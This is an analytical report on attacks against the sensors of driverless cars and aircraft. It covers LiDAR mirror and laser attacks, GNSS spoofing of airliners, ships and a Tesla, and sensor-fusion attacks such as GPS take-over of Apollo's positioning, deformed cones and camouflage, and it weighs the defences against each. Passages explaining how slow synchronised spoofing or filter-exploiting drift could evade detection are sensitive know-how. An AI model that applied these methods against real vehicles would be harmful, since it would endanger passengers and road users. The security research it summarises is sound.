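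Mirrors require a different check. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) found in *MirrorGuard* that the 2020 test for beams passing through a solid car missed all 191 mirror images they tried it on. Their own software looks for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors, then for points that appear behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the sensor cannot have measured those points directly. The points also tend to be dim because the light reflects off the mirror twice, and if the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light each time, only ρ² of the power remains.

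On nine recordings of the earlier mirror attack, the software removed 96 per cent of the false object's points and deleted only 483 of 22.9 million other points. In closed-loop simulation, the unprotected car stopped in all 20 attacks, and the protected car stopped in none. A following car, added in further runs, hit the unprotected car in all five and never hit the protected one.

The software waits until it has observed a suspicious object in several scans, which delayed the affected points by 0.73 seconds in the simulation. A car at 20 km/h travels about four metres in that time. At 35 km/h, the check missed some reflections because they appeared in too few scans. It does not cover mirrors that hide objects, curved mirrors or moving mirrors, and Bouferroum and colleagues have yet to test it properly on wet roads and glass buildings. These surfaces produce harmless reflections every day,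 and a defence that deleted real objects near shop windows would be dangerous even without an attacker.

Some vehicles also use LiDAR to estimate their position by matching each scan to earlier ones, and false points can shift that estimate. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shifted it even in cities and indoors, where many distinctive shapes usually keep the match stable. They also showed that software can detect the attack and reduce its effect by comparing the estimated movement with readings from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser cannot reach.

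Adding more LiDARs gives limited protection. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note that the sensors' fields of view rarely overlap, because overlapping LiDARs interfere with each other, so an attacker may need to deceive only one. Cameras and radar are more independent of LiDAR, but the car then has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree, as it does with a phantom. An attacker may also deceive a camera and a LiDAR together.

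### A removed obstacle and heavy rain

Rain also removes points from a LiDAR's view, and developers test for it. Waymo's operating domain, for example, includes all rain. A car that can drive safely with 30 per cent of its points missing might also cope with an attack that removes fewer.

The total number of points lost is a poor guide to the danger, though. If a LiDAR with a full-circle view loses every point in a sector 20 degrees wide, it loses only about 6 per cent of its horizontal view, far less than the 30 per cent lost to rain, but that sector may contain the only pedestrian on the road. A monitor that counted missing points would rate the rain as more serious. It might not detect the attack at all, because flooding replaces many of the true points with false ones.

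The moving-vehicle tests suggest that an attacker has to remove about 95 per cent of a pedestrian's points to make the detector miss the person. For a hypothetical pedestrian who returns 50 points, that means at least 48. If rain removed each point independently with a probability of 30 per cent, it would practically never remove that many. Even at 80 per cent, it would do so in only about one scan in 800, and the next scan, typically a tenth of a second later, would almost certainly show the pedestrian again. By contrast, the laser removed at least 97 per cent of the pedestrian's points on the Horizon from 70 metres down to 20, and a car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to cover those 50 metres.

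In real rain, spray from a lorry can hide a whole car, and mud can block one part of a sensor for the rest of a trip. But developers can measure spray because it tends to occur behind large vehicles on wet roads, and a self-check can find mud because it blocks the same sector wherever the car goes. An attacker's laser at a pedestrian crossing empties the sector that contains the crossing while someone is crossing, and stops once the car has passed. Developers could not learn how often this happens from driving in the rain, however much of it they did.

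The car's software could still check each direction separately, treat an area full of random points as unknown instead of empty, and slow down until another sensor has confirmed what is there. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues recommend slowing down, as human drivers should when they cannot see. The attacker could then still delay the car, but would find it harder to cause a crash. These measures would not help with a cone hidden by a mirror, because the returns from that direction look like ordinary road.

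## False satellite-navigation signals in service

The laser and mirror attacks on LiDAR were experiments, but false satellite-navigation signals reach airliners every day, mostly because armed forces transmit them to mislead drones and missiles. Unlike the detectors discussed so far, a satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position with fixed equations rather than a learned model, so retraining cannot fix it. The case matters because no other manipulation of a vehicle's sensors happens on this scale in ordinary service, and aviation has had several years to respond.

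### Position and time from signal delays

Each GNSS satellite broadcasts a signal giving its position and the time of transmission. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get a distance. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so the delay is at least 67 milliseconds. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

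The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a much cheaper one, so it treats its own clock error as something else to solve for. For each satellite i, it has the equation

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. The three coordinates of x and the clock error b make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The solution gives the exact time as well as the position, and many aircraft systems use that time.

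To move a receiver's calculated position, an attacker has to change the signals' delays relative to one another. If every signal arrives one microsecond late, all the measured distances grow by 300 metres, but the receiver's clock correction absorbs the whole error and the position stays the same. An attacker who transmits a complete set of false signals can change the relative delays, and the receiver then calculates a wrong position even though it solves its equations correctly.

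Satellite-navigation signals can be imitated because they are weak, at around 10⁻¹⁶ watts on the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Their format is public, which lets any manufacturer build a receiver, and most civil signals contain nothing that proves where they came from. Jamming is even simpler because the transmitter only has to broadcast noise.

Many aviation receivers check their measurements by using more than four satellites. If one satellite is faulty, its measured distance is inconsistent with the others. But a complete set of false signals can be fully consistent, and Aviation Week's *Spoofing* notes that an attack reproducing the real satellites' geometry can sometimes pass this check.

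Adam Price of Spirent, a company that makes navigation test equipment, distinguishes crude from synchronised attacks in Aerospace Innovations' *The imitation game*. A crude attack broadcasts signals unrelated to the real ones, which usually makes the calculated position jump. The false position may move in circles, or the attacker may place it at an airport because many drones ground themselves when they appear to be in restricted airspace. A synchronised attack first matches the real signals, so the position starts out correct, and then shifts it by small amounts. Price thinks a pilot with no other reference would find this hard to notice.

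### How often it happens

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, recorded 67 per cent more jamming incidents and 193 per cent more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. These figures come from a database in which airlines share incident data. A year earlier, IATA had announced much larger rises from the same database, as Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) reported. IATA also collects data that aircraft record automatically, and published it in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

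| What IATA counted | Source of the count | Period | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming incidents | Shared incident data | 2023 to 2025 | 67% |
| Spoofing incidents | Shared incident data | 2023 to 2025 | 193% |
| All interference | Shared incident data | 2023 to 2024 | 175% |
| Spoofing incidents | Shared incident data | 2023 to 2024 | 500% |
| GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | Aircraft recordings | 2023 to 2025 | 43% (39.9 to 57.1) |

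If the two spoofing figures are comparable, spoofing fell by about half in 2025, from six times its 2023 level to about three times. The drop could be real, but it could also reflect a change in which airlines share data or in how IATA adjusts for traffic. The aircraft recordings, which do not depend on anyone filing a report, show nearly all of the increase in 2024, with a rate of 56.1 that year and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. However, they count lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing. The safest reading is that interference rose steeply in 2024 and then stayed high, while the size of the rise in spoofing is uncertain.

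Pilots report only a small share of interference events. In *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (2026), Berz, head of navigation at the European air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, compared pilot reports with events detected from data between December 2025 and May 2026. The monthly number of reports ranged from 2.6 to 8.1 per cent of the number of detected events. A shift from the bottom of that range to the top would triple the number of reports even if interference stayed constant. IATA's 193 per cent increase is also roughly a tripling, so changes in reporting habits could in principle account for much of it.

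According to a Honeywell manager quoted by Aviation Week, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. He said the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. Honeywell sells protection against spoofing, but his multiplier is not far above the top of Berz's range. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) dates these events to 2025, but the article it summarises gives 2024.

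National counts of interference depend partly on reporting rules. India recorded 1,951 cases in the two years after its regulator made reporting mandatory, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). Exposure is much wider than these counts show. The EU's defence commissioner, quoted by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, said that about 40 per cent of civil flights in Europe take place in affected zones.

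### One false position inside an aircraft

An airliner's satellite-navigation receiver supplies position and time to many other systems, so one false signal can cause several faults that seem unrelated. EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) lists the effects that crews have encountered.

Clock errors are the least visible of these effects. A false signal can contain the wrong time or date, which disturbs the fuel calculation and the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. A wrong clock can also cause the data link system to discard text messages between pilots and controllers. A pilot who sees a message fail has no obvious reason to suspect the navigation signal.

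The inertial reference system should be the main safeguard because it needs no outside signal. It measures the aircraft's accelerations and rotations and adds them up to track movement from a known starting point. Errors accumulate, typically by about a nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) an hour, so many aircraft correct the inertial position with GNSS. During jamming, the correction stops and the inertial system continues without it. During spoofing, the correction may continue with false data, which moves the combined position away from the true one and leaves the aircraft without an independent inertial fallback.

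The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground. If the false position is in mountains, the system can sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising safely above a plain. Pilots learn to respond to that warning at once. EASA has recorded cases in which pilots climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers, and notes that terrain warnings take priority over alerts about other aircraft. Berz considers these unplanned climbs the most severe threat from interference.

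A false position over flat ground can also suppress a genuine warning. Some crews deal with false alarms by switching off automatic functions, according to BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026), but the aircraft then lacks that protection if it later descends towards real mountains. Developers face the same trade-off when they design a car to ignore suspected phantoms, though pilots have to make the decision again on each flight.

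Finally, the error can reach controllers and nearby aircraft. They follow airliners using the position each one regularly broadcasts through a system called ADS-B, and that broadcast may be false if the onboard position is. A controller with radar can compare the broadcast with the radar position, but in places without radar the broadcast may be the main source of the aircraft's position.

The cockpit has no alert that distinguishes spoofing from jamming, so crews have to infer spoofing from symptoms such as a shift in the map, a clock error, or a ground speed implausible for the airspeed. BB.LV reported a case in which the displayed position jumped from Lithuania to the North Sea, a change any pilot would recognize as false.

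### Persistence after exposure

The effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. Berz presented an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. It used the integrity value that each aircraft broadcasts with its position. This value ranges from 0 (uncertainty above 20 nautical miles, or 37 kilometres) to 11 (true position within 7.5 metres), and 7 or more counts as good.

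About 74 per cent of the flights broadcast a good value once they had left the area. About 16 per cent recovered later, at various points over Europe. The remaining 10 per cent, about 40 flights, were still broadcasting 0 when they entered oceanic airspace. By then they had spent hours crossing the continent, during which a healthy receiver could have locked on to genuine signals.

A zero describes the position derived from GNSS, so the crews of the 40 aircraft over the Atlantic may still have had a sound inertial position. However, inertial errors grow during a long crossing. One standard for North Atlantic routes, RNP 4, requires an aircraft to stay within four nautical miles of its intended track 95 per cent of the time. An inertial system that drifts by one nautical mile an hour would reach that limit in about four hours, and there are no ground beacons in mid-ocean to correct it. Berz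 notes that affected aircraft may no longer qualify for such routes.

The sample included only flights known to have encountered spoofing in one region, so the 10 per cent failure rate cannot be generalised to all interference. But slow recovery is common elsewhere too. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, issued a bulletin in early 2025 about the effect on North Atlantic traffic, according to Aviation Week, although the spoofing usually occurs before aircraft get there.

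### Maps, procedures and ground beacons

The recommendations in EASA's bulletin, revised in July 2026, are not mandatory because the agency does not consider the interference an unsafe condition that would justify a binding order. Before a flight into a known affected area, EASA recommends that the airline check that the aircraft's backup systems work and do not rely on GNSS, and plan extra fuel for longer approaches and holding. During the flight, the crew should compare the GNSS position with other navigation aids and the GNSS time with another clock. If false terrain warnings force a climb, the pilot should report "GNSS pull up" so the controller knows the probable cause and can keep other aircraft clear.

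EASA (2026) updates a list of affected areas weekly. The agency calculates the daily share of aircraft whose broadcast integrity value has dropped below 7 after a long enough period of good values, and averages it over 7 and 30 days. It also searches for consecutive positions that would require a physically impossible speed, a sign of spoofing. On 25 November 2026, Ankara was at the top of the 7-day list, which contained 43 flight information regions, the blocks of airspace that countries define for traffic services.

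After 13 EU countries sent a letter asking for action, EASA and EUROCONTROL published a longer-term plan in March, the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). It assumes that interference will persist and aims to contain it for at least three years while manufacturers develop better equipment. The plan reports that no real-time monitoring tools were in use, few flight simulators could reproduce interference, and warnings to pilots were inconsistent between countries. It sets a 2028 target for aircraft that can restore their GNSS function after interference. A new receiver standard, now in preparation, would require recovery once the aircraft has left the affected area.

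Until then, the main alternative is older radio equipment on the ground. One type of beacon gives the aircraft its bearing. Another, distance measuring equipment, gives its distance by timing the reply to a radio pulse. Distances from two beacons narrow the aircraft's position to two points, and its approximate location is usually enough to tell which is correct. The instrument landing system guides the aircraft to the runway. Airlines and governments had been reducing their reliance on these beacons because GNSS was cheaper and more flexible, and some areas now have few left. According to the plan, interference has, in very severe cases, affected the flights that inspect and calibrate the beacons.

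### What authentication would add

Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, has begun to authenticate its civil signals. Each satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code, sends the code with its navigation message, and releases the key later. The receiver stores the code until the key arrives, then uses the key to check it. A forger cannot produce a valid code for a new message in time, because the key is still secret when the message arrives.

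This protects the contents of the message but not its time of arrival. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them (meaconing) passes on valid codes with an extra delay. The delay is the same for every satellite, so a receiver solving the equation above treats it as clock error and calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. A receiver with a good independent clock might detect the delay. Authentication does not protect against jamming.

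Airliners cannot yet use Galileo's authentication. RNT Foundation's *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026) points out that GPS is the only satellite system authorised for commercial passenger aircraft. The coming receiver standard will support Galileo and its authentication, according to Aerospace Innovations, but fleets change slowly. Antennas with several elements could help with both kinds of attack, because real signals come from all over the sky, while false ones often come from a single direction. A European working group has only recently begun to write requirements for these antennas.

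### Ships and cars

Ships have the same receivers and often fewer alternatives to satellite navigation. Around March 2026, more than 1,100 vessels in and near the Strait of Hormuz reported GPS interference within 24 hours, according to RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming*. Those crews knew something was wrong, but Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin showed in 2013 that a crew might not. With the owner's permission, they gradually replaced the GPS signals reaching a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, with false ones in the Mediterranean. No alarm sounded, and the crew steered the yacht hundreds of metres off course while correcting for a drift that wasn't real.

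In 2019, Regulus Cyber, a company that sells protection against spoofing, tested a Tesla Model 3 using Navigate on Autopilot, which follows a planned route and takes highway exits. The company reported that false signals made the car behave as if its exit were just ahead when it was still about three miles (5 kilometres) away. The car braked sharply, signalled and turned off the road into a stopping area. The testers had fixed their antenna to the car's roof, so the result is better evidence of how the car responded to a false position than of how easily a stranger could supply one. Cars that combine GNSS with LiDAR, cameras and stored maps are harder to mislead in this way, though not immune.

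### When an attack becomes an operating condition

The aviation industry increasingly treats GNSS interference much as it treats bad weather. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, describes it for EASA as part of an "operational reality" that crews must understand, manage and report. Berz says that flying with compromised GNSS has become normal operations in some airspace. Airlines have thus moved an attack from outside their operating domain to inside it, subject to conditions.

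This was possible because interference has three properties that a patch on one stop sign lacks. It is frequent enough for engineers to measure its effects and for crews to practise their response. It returns to the same regions often enough to map. Most of it is also crude enough that a pilot who knows the symptoms can recognise it.

The overall safety record is weak evidence that the approach works. Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024 (IATA, 2026), but 51 accidents in a year are too few to reveal a modest increase in one kind of risk. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backup systems, says interference has already killed people, but it does not name a case.

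The mapping is less dependable than it appears from the lists. EASA's bulletin warns that interference and its effects cannot be predicted. On 25 November the Emirates region was second on the 7-day list but absent from the 30-day list, probably because a sudden outbreak had been averaged with three quiet weeks. An airline planning from the 30-day list would have missed it. A map of where interference occurs also omits aircraft that carry its effects elsewhere, such as the flights that crossed Europe with no usable GNSS position.

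Success may also reduce reporting. Reports of harmless jamming have become so numerous that EASA now lets airlines stop sending them and relies on broadcast data for the statistics. This is sensible for jamming, and the agency still wants every case of spoofing reported. But broadcast data cannot show how a tired crew responded to a false terrain warning, and people tend to report events less once they seem normal.

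Recognition is the weakest of the three. EASA's algorithm flags poor integrity values and impossible speeds. A synchronised attack that moved the position slowly could produce neither, so it might go unnoticed in the cockpit and be missing from the map. Comparison with the inertial system would not necessarily expose it. If the false position moved away from the true one at one nautical mile an hour, the difference would look like ordinary inertial drift, but after ten minutes the error would be about 300 metres, several times the width of a runway.

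Nobody has reported an attack adapted to the weaknesses of a particular airliner in service. Mark Watson of EUROCAE, which writes European aviation equipment standards, told Aerospace Innovations that the disruption to civil aviation appears to be a side effect of conflict and not any party's intention. Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), thinks that interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive. Even if he is right, interference that affects every aircraft in a large region is not adapted to the weaknesses of one of them.

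Aviation's experience is limited evidence about attacks on airliners, because whoever transmits the false signals is usually trying to defeat a drone. The signals are deliberate, but for airliners they resemble a natural hazard, since the sender gains nothing from changing tactics when airline crews learn to cope. Someone who wanted an airliner to fail would have reason to attack rarely, in a place not already mapped for spoofing, and without causing an obvious jump in position. The action plan addresses this possibility by giving EASA until the end of 2026 to take proactive measures against "targeted spoofing".

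Some present measures would also help against that attacker. A distance from a ground beacon is just as useful against a slow false drift as against a sudden jump, provided that a person or software keeps comparing it with the satellite position. Frequent crude interference has given airlines a reason to keep the beacons and practise with them, an expense they would have had trouble justifying for an attack that had never happened.

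## Attacks that deceive several sensors at once

Developers of driverless vehicles argue for combining cameras, LiDAR, radar and GNSS because sensors that fail for different reasons seldom fail together. This redundancy is a reasonable defence against most of the attacks described so far, such as stickers that mislead cameras but not LiDAR, or false satellite signals that mislead GNSS receivers but not cameras. It is a weaker defence against an attacker who can deceive all the sensors at once or make the fusion software discard the correct readings.

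### One in a million

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle one time in a million. This makes the vehicle safer and much easier to test, because each sensor can be tested separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the whole system misses fewer than one obstacle in a million, a developer needs about three million test obstacles without a miss. Showing that one sensor misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes only about 3,000.

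Without the assumption of independence, the calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera has missed)

If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million only if their failures are independent. But a low, dark object in heavy rain is hard for both to detect. If the LiDAR misses one in ten of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many.

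Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, found correlated errors in neural networks doing the same task, even when the networks had different designs and separate training data. Using different simulated sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to justify the hoped-for reduction in testing. The sensor experiments used flat views of three-dimensional handwritten digits, so they are stronger evidence of the need to measure independence than of how strongly errors correlate in traffic.

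If both sensors nearly always miss a certain object, an attacker can make the second factor close to one just by putting that object on the road.

### How fusion combines the data

In early fusion, the software combines raw or lightly processed data from the sensors, and one network detects objects in the combined data. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their detections. Many recent systems fall in between, partly processing each sensor's data separately before merging it.

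Late fusion needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose that each sensor also reports a false obstacle in one scene in 1,000, again independently.

| Rule | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| React if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| React only if both report it | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Under the "either" rule, the vehicle accepts an obstacle if either sensor reports it, so an attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to create a phantom. Under the "both" rule, which requires the two sensors to agree, the reverse is true. A developer can mix the rules, for example by making the vehicle brake gently for an obstacle that only one sensor reports, but no rule fully protects against both kinds of attack.

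Requiring a camera and LiDAR to agree doesn't always stop an attack on one of them. A camera measures direction well but distance badly, so a rectangle around a car in the image could match a car anywhere in a widening pyramid of space, called a frustum. False LiDAR points inside the frustum line up with the real car in the image, so both sensors report a car, but the software can get its distance wrong. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 attack of this type that deceived all eight algorithms tested, some of which fused camera and LiDAR data.

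Early fusion can give the network more information, but it leaves no separate results from each sensor to compare, and the network may learn to depend mostly on one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, found this dependence in five published models, which used mid-level or late fusion. They disturbed recorded data from one sensor at a time. Strong motion blur in the camera images lowered the detection scores of the two object-detection models by about 25 per cent, while deleting 70 per cent of the radar points lowered them by less than 3 per cent.

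Blur and missing points are not equivalent disturbances, so the comparison is rough. The difference arises because such detectors, according to Zhou and colleagues, commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The radar can improve the estimated position of a pedestrian the camera has found, but it cannot add one the camera has missed. A car with both sensors may therefore not have two independent chances to detect an obstacle.

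### How a false position can take over

Vehicles also use sensor fusion to estimate their position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied Apollo's positioning software, which combines GNSS, motion sensors and LiDAR scans matched to a stored map. The software's reported average error is 5.4 centimetres.

The software uses a Kalman filter, which weights each new measurement by how uncertain it is. In one dimension, the update is:

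new estimate = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

The filter treats a new measurement z as an outlier if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds about 3.84, where x is the current estimate and P and R are the uncertainties of the estimate and the measurement, expressed as variances.

Both formulas favour an attacker when P is large. In an invented example, GNSS has a typical error of 10 centimetres. If the estimate has a typical error of 5 centimetres, the largest false reading that passes the outlier test moves it by about 4 centimetres. If the estimate's typical error is four times as large, at 20 centimetres, the largest such reading moves it by about 35 centimetres, roughly eight times as far.

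The LiDAR normally corrects the error caused by false GNSS readings, because it supplies five positions for every one from GNSS. In artificial data without sensor noise, even the most effective sequence of false readings over ten seconds moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres. But in a four-minute recording of a real drive, 14 per cent of the ten-second periods allowed an error of more than two metres, and in these periods the error grew exponentially. Once the false readings had moved the estimate far enough, the correct LiDAR positions failed the outlier test and the filter stopped using them. Shen and colleagues, who call this the take-over effect, traced it mainly to moments when the filter's estimate or the LiDAR's position was already uncertain.

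An attacker cannot observe that uncertainty directly, so the attack began with a small false offset and increased it only if the car started to drift. The car drifts in the opposite direction to the offset because, if the software places it too far to the right, it steers left towards the calculated centre of the lane.

The researchers tested the attack on six recordings, one from Apollo and five from a public dataset. They counted an error of about 0.9 metres on a local road, or 1.9 metres on a highway, as driving off the road, and an error of 2.4 or 2.9 metres, respectively, as entering the oncoming lane.

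| Test, with up to two minutes for the attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest result of the six | 97% | About 91% |
| Settings chosen on four recordings and tried on a fifth, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random false positions, Apollo recording only | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The middle row is the most realistic, because an attacker would have to choose the settings before meeting the target. An attacker with two minutes also has more chances to succeed. On the Apollo recording, 24 per cent of ten-second periods allowed an error large enough to take the vehicle off the road. If the twelve periods in two minutes were independent, at least one would be vulnerable 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.76¹²). They are not independent, and the 24 per cent assumes ideal false readings, but the calculation shows how a defence that usually works can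 fail against repeated attempts.

The researchers simulated all the false GNSS readings; they transmitted no radio signals and attacked no moving car. They assumed that an attacker could follow the target closely and measure its position to within centimetres. For the five public recordings they also had to assume perfect LiDAR positions, an assumption that made the attack harder. When they added the steering response to the Apollo recording, the success rates were still 97.0 and 93.9 per cent. In a separate simulation, the complete Apollo system drove into a barrier or a stop sign.

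The car's camera could have detected the lane departure, but Apollo did not use it for this. Apollo's perception software searched for obstacles, and only its positioning software determined where the car was in its lane. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the estimated position with the lane lines the camera detects. They acknowledge that faded lines and deliberate lane changes would complicate the comparison, and that an attacker can alter lane lines too. Detecting the attack would not reveal the car's true position, so the car might have to stop in a highway lane.

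### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

The GNSS attack deceived one sensor and made the filter reject another. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead looked for one object that would deceive two sensors at once. They altered the object's shape because shape affects both the shading in the camera image and the positions of the LiDAR points, whereas a printed colour pattern barely affects LiDAR. They used a computer to deform ordinary objects until both detectors missed them, limiting the changes so that the objects looked merely worn.

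This was a white-box attack on detectors from Apollo and Autoware, both of which used late fusion with fixed rules. The attack counted as successful only if both the camera and LiDAR detectors missed the object. No fusion rule could then recover the object, because there were no detections of it to combine.

| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object | Deformed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects rendered into 100 recorded scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Detected in all | Missed in 91–100%, depending on object and detectors |
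| Full-size cube on a road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone at 1:6.67 scale | Camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
| Complete Apollo system in simulation, 30 km/h | Camera and LiDAR | Car stopped in all 100 runs | Car hit it in all 100 runs |

The attack succeeded on traffic cones in 100 per cent of the recorded scenes. Random deformations of about the same average size hid the cone from both detectors in only 8 per cent. A developer who tested battered cones would find some weakness but greatly underestimate the effect of a deliberately chosen shape. The 105 people surveyed generally thought the deformed cone looked as innocent as an ordinary one.

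The full-size physical test had no camera, because the researchers lost access to the vehicle, and the physical test with both sensors used a miniature road. The cone in the miniature test was the equivalent of only about three metres from the car, too close for a car at normal speed to stop. The evidence that both sensors miss the cone from farther away comes from rendered images and point clouds, where the attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres. Studies of printed patches have shown that such simulated results can overstate how well an attack works in the physical world.

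An object made for one pair of detectors deceived other pairs about 75 per cent of the time. However, the four pairs shared components, so this is weak evidence that the object would deceive another company's car. The best of the simple image and point-cloud filters reduced the attack's success rate with cones from 100 to 66 per cent without causing the system to miss ordinary cones. Cao and colleagues did not test neural-network fusion or adding radar. Radar might have detected the cone, although *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

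### A simulated phantom in camera and LiDAR data

Few studies examine attacks that deceive several sensors at once. In their April 2026 review of 48 papers on perception attacks, Khan and colleagues found only seven that investigated sensor fusion, and several of those attacked just one of the fused sensors. They attribute the shortage partly to cost and to companies keeping their fusion software private. They also criticise the common practice of demonstrating an attack on one sensor and recommending fusion as the remedy without testing whether fusion would stop it.

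The review proposes its own appearing attack, in which an infrared laser projects the image of a pedestrian for the camera while a second device injects matching points into the LiDAR data. The researchers tested it only in simulation, without either device, by pasting a photograph of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and adding LiDAR points at the corresponding position. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

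This is weak evidence of a fusion failure. The paper shows one scene and reports no comparison with the false picture or the false points alone. It calls the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere lists it among models that use only LiDAR. If PointPillars received only LiDAR data, the pasted pedestrian had no effect on the result. The simulation also omitted the main physical difficulties, such as the filters in car cameras that block most infrared light. The two false signals would have to match in time as well as position, because a car at 60 km/h travels about 80 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

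### Camouflage against six cameras

Some manufacturers rely on several cameras instead of different types of sensor. The software merges their images into one overhead map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. A second camera helps if mud covers the first, but both record the same deceptive painted pattern, and the same network processes their images.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a pattern for a whole car, designed to work from any side. The pattern alters the part of the merged bird's-eye-view map where the car should appear, whereas earlier methods tried to lower a detector's final confidence score. Because many models build such a map, the pattern was more likely to work on models it wasn't designed against.

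The researchers printed the pattern, covered a full-size Audi with it, and photographed the car with six cameras arranged like those on a self-driving test vehicle. They collected 150 samples with the pattern and 150 with normal paint, at various distances and angles.

| Model | Attacker's knowledge | Share of previously detected cars missed |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | Full | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | None of its internal details | 47.0% |
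| BEVDet-R50 | None of its internal details | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | None of its internal details | 42.1% |

The average for the three unfamiliar models was 51 per cent, almost the same as for the known one. This is good evidence that the pattern transfers between research models, but much weaker evidence that a car would crash, because the models did not control a vehicle. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one enough, so some "missed" cars may have been detected in slightly the wrong place, and a real system might still have braked for them. A tracker could also fill in some missed frames.

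In simulation, retraining on 500 camouflaged examples raised BEVFormer-base's detection score from 0.191 to 0.615, close to the 0.618 it scored without the camouflage. BEVFormer-small recovered less, from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for normal paint. Lyu and colleagues did not report designing a new pattern against the retrained models, as an attacker could. The attack targeted only cameras, and paint does not normally hide a car's shape from LiDAR.

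### Does fusion still protect the car?

Defenders of fusion can reply that it is useful even when imperfect, because it makes attacks harder, often forces the attacker to coordinate precisely, and lets the car compare its sensors. Much of the evidence for this comes from the attack studies. In most periods of the Apollo recording, false GNSS readings could not push the car off the road, and random false positions almost never did. Cao and colleagues had to find a new method because neither stickers nor lasers had been shown to deceive both sensors.

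The argument that deceiving several sensors at once requires difficult coordination is strongest for attacks that use signals. An attacker aiming two lasers at a moving car must keep their effects consistent the whole time, whereas a deformed cone affects the camera and LiDAR consistently because it is one real object. Designing the cone takes skill and detailed knowledge of the detectors, but someone with neither can place a finished copy.

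Contradictions between sensors help expose an attack mainly when at least one sensor is right. They could expose a flat picture of a pedestrian or a false position that conflicts with the lane lines, but not the deformed cone, because both detectors miss it.

A car also has to handle harmless disagreements between its sensors. At the miss rates in the first example, the camera and LiDAR of a car that passes 10,000 obstacles a day would disagree on about 20 of them. The car could not make an emergency stop each time.

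The Apollo tests found failures in two different parts of a system built for real vehicles, which is strong evidence that fusion does not guarantee security. There is also fairly good evidence that fusion stops many simple attacks. It is not known how often a capable attacker would succeed against a current driverless taxi. The strongest attacks relied on detailed knowledge of the software or repeated trials on the same model of car, and the Apollo versions tested are now at least five years old. When researchers tried published sticker attacks on commercial cars, the attacks succeeded far less often than the original papers had reported, and attacks on fusion might show a similar drop.

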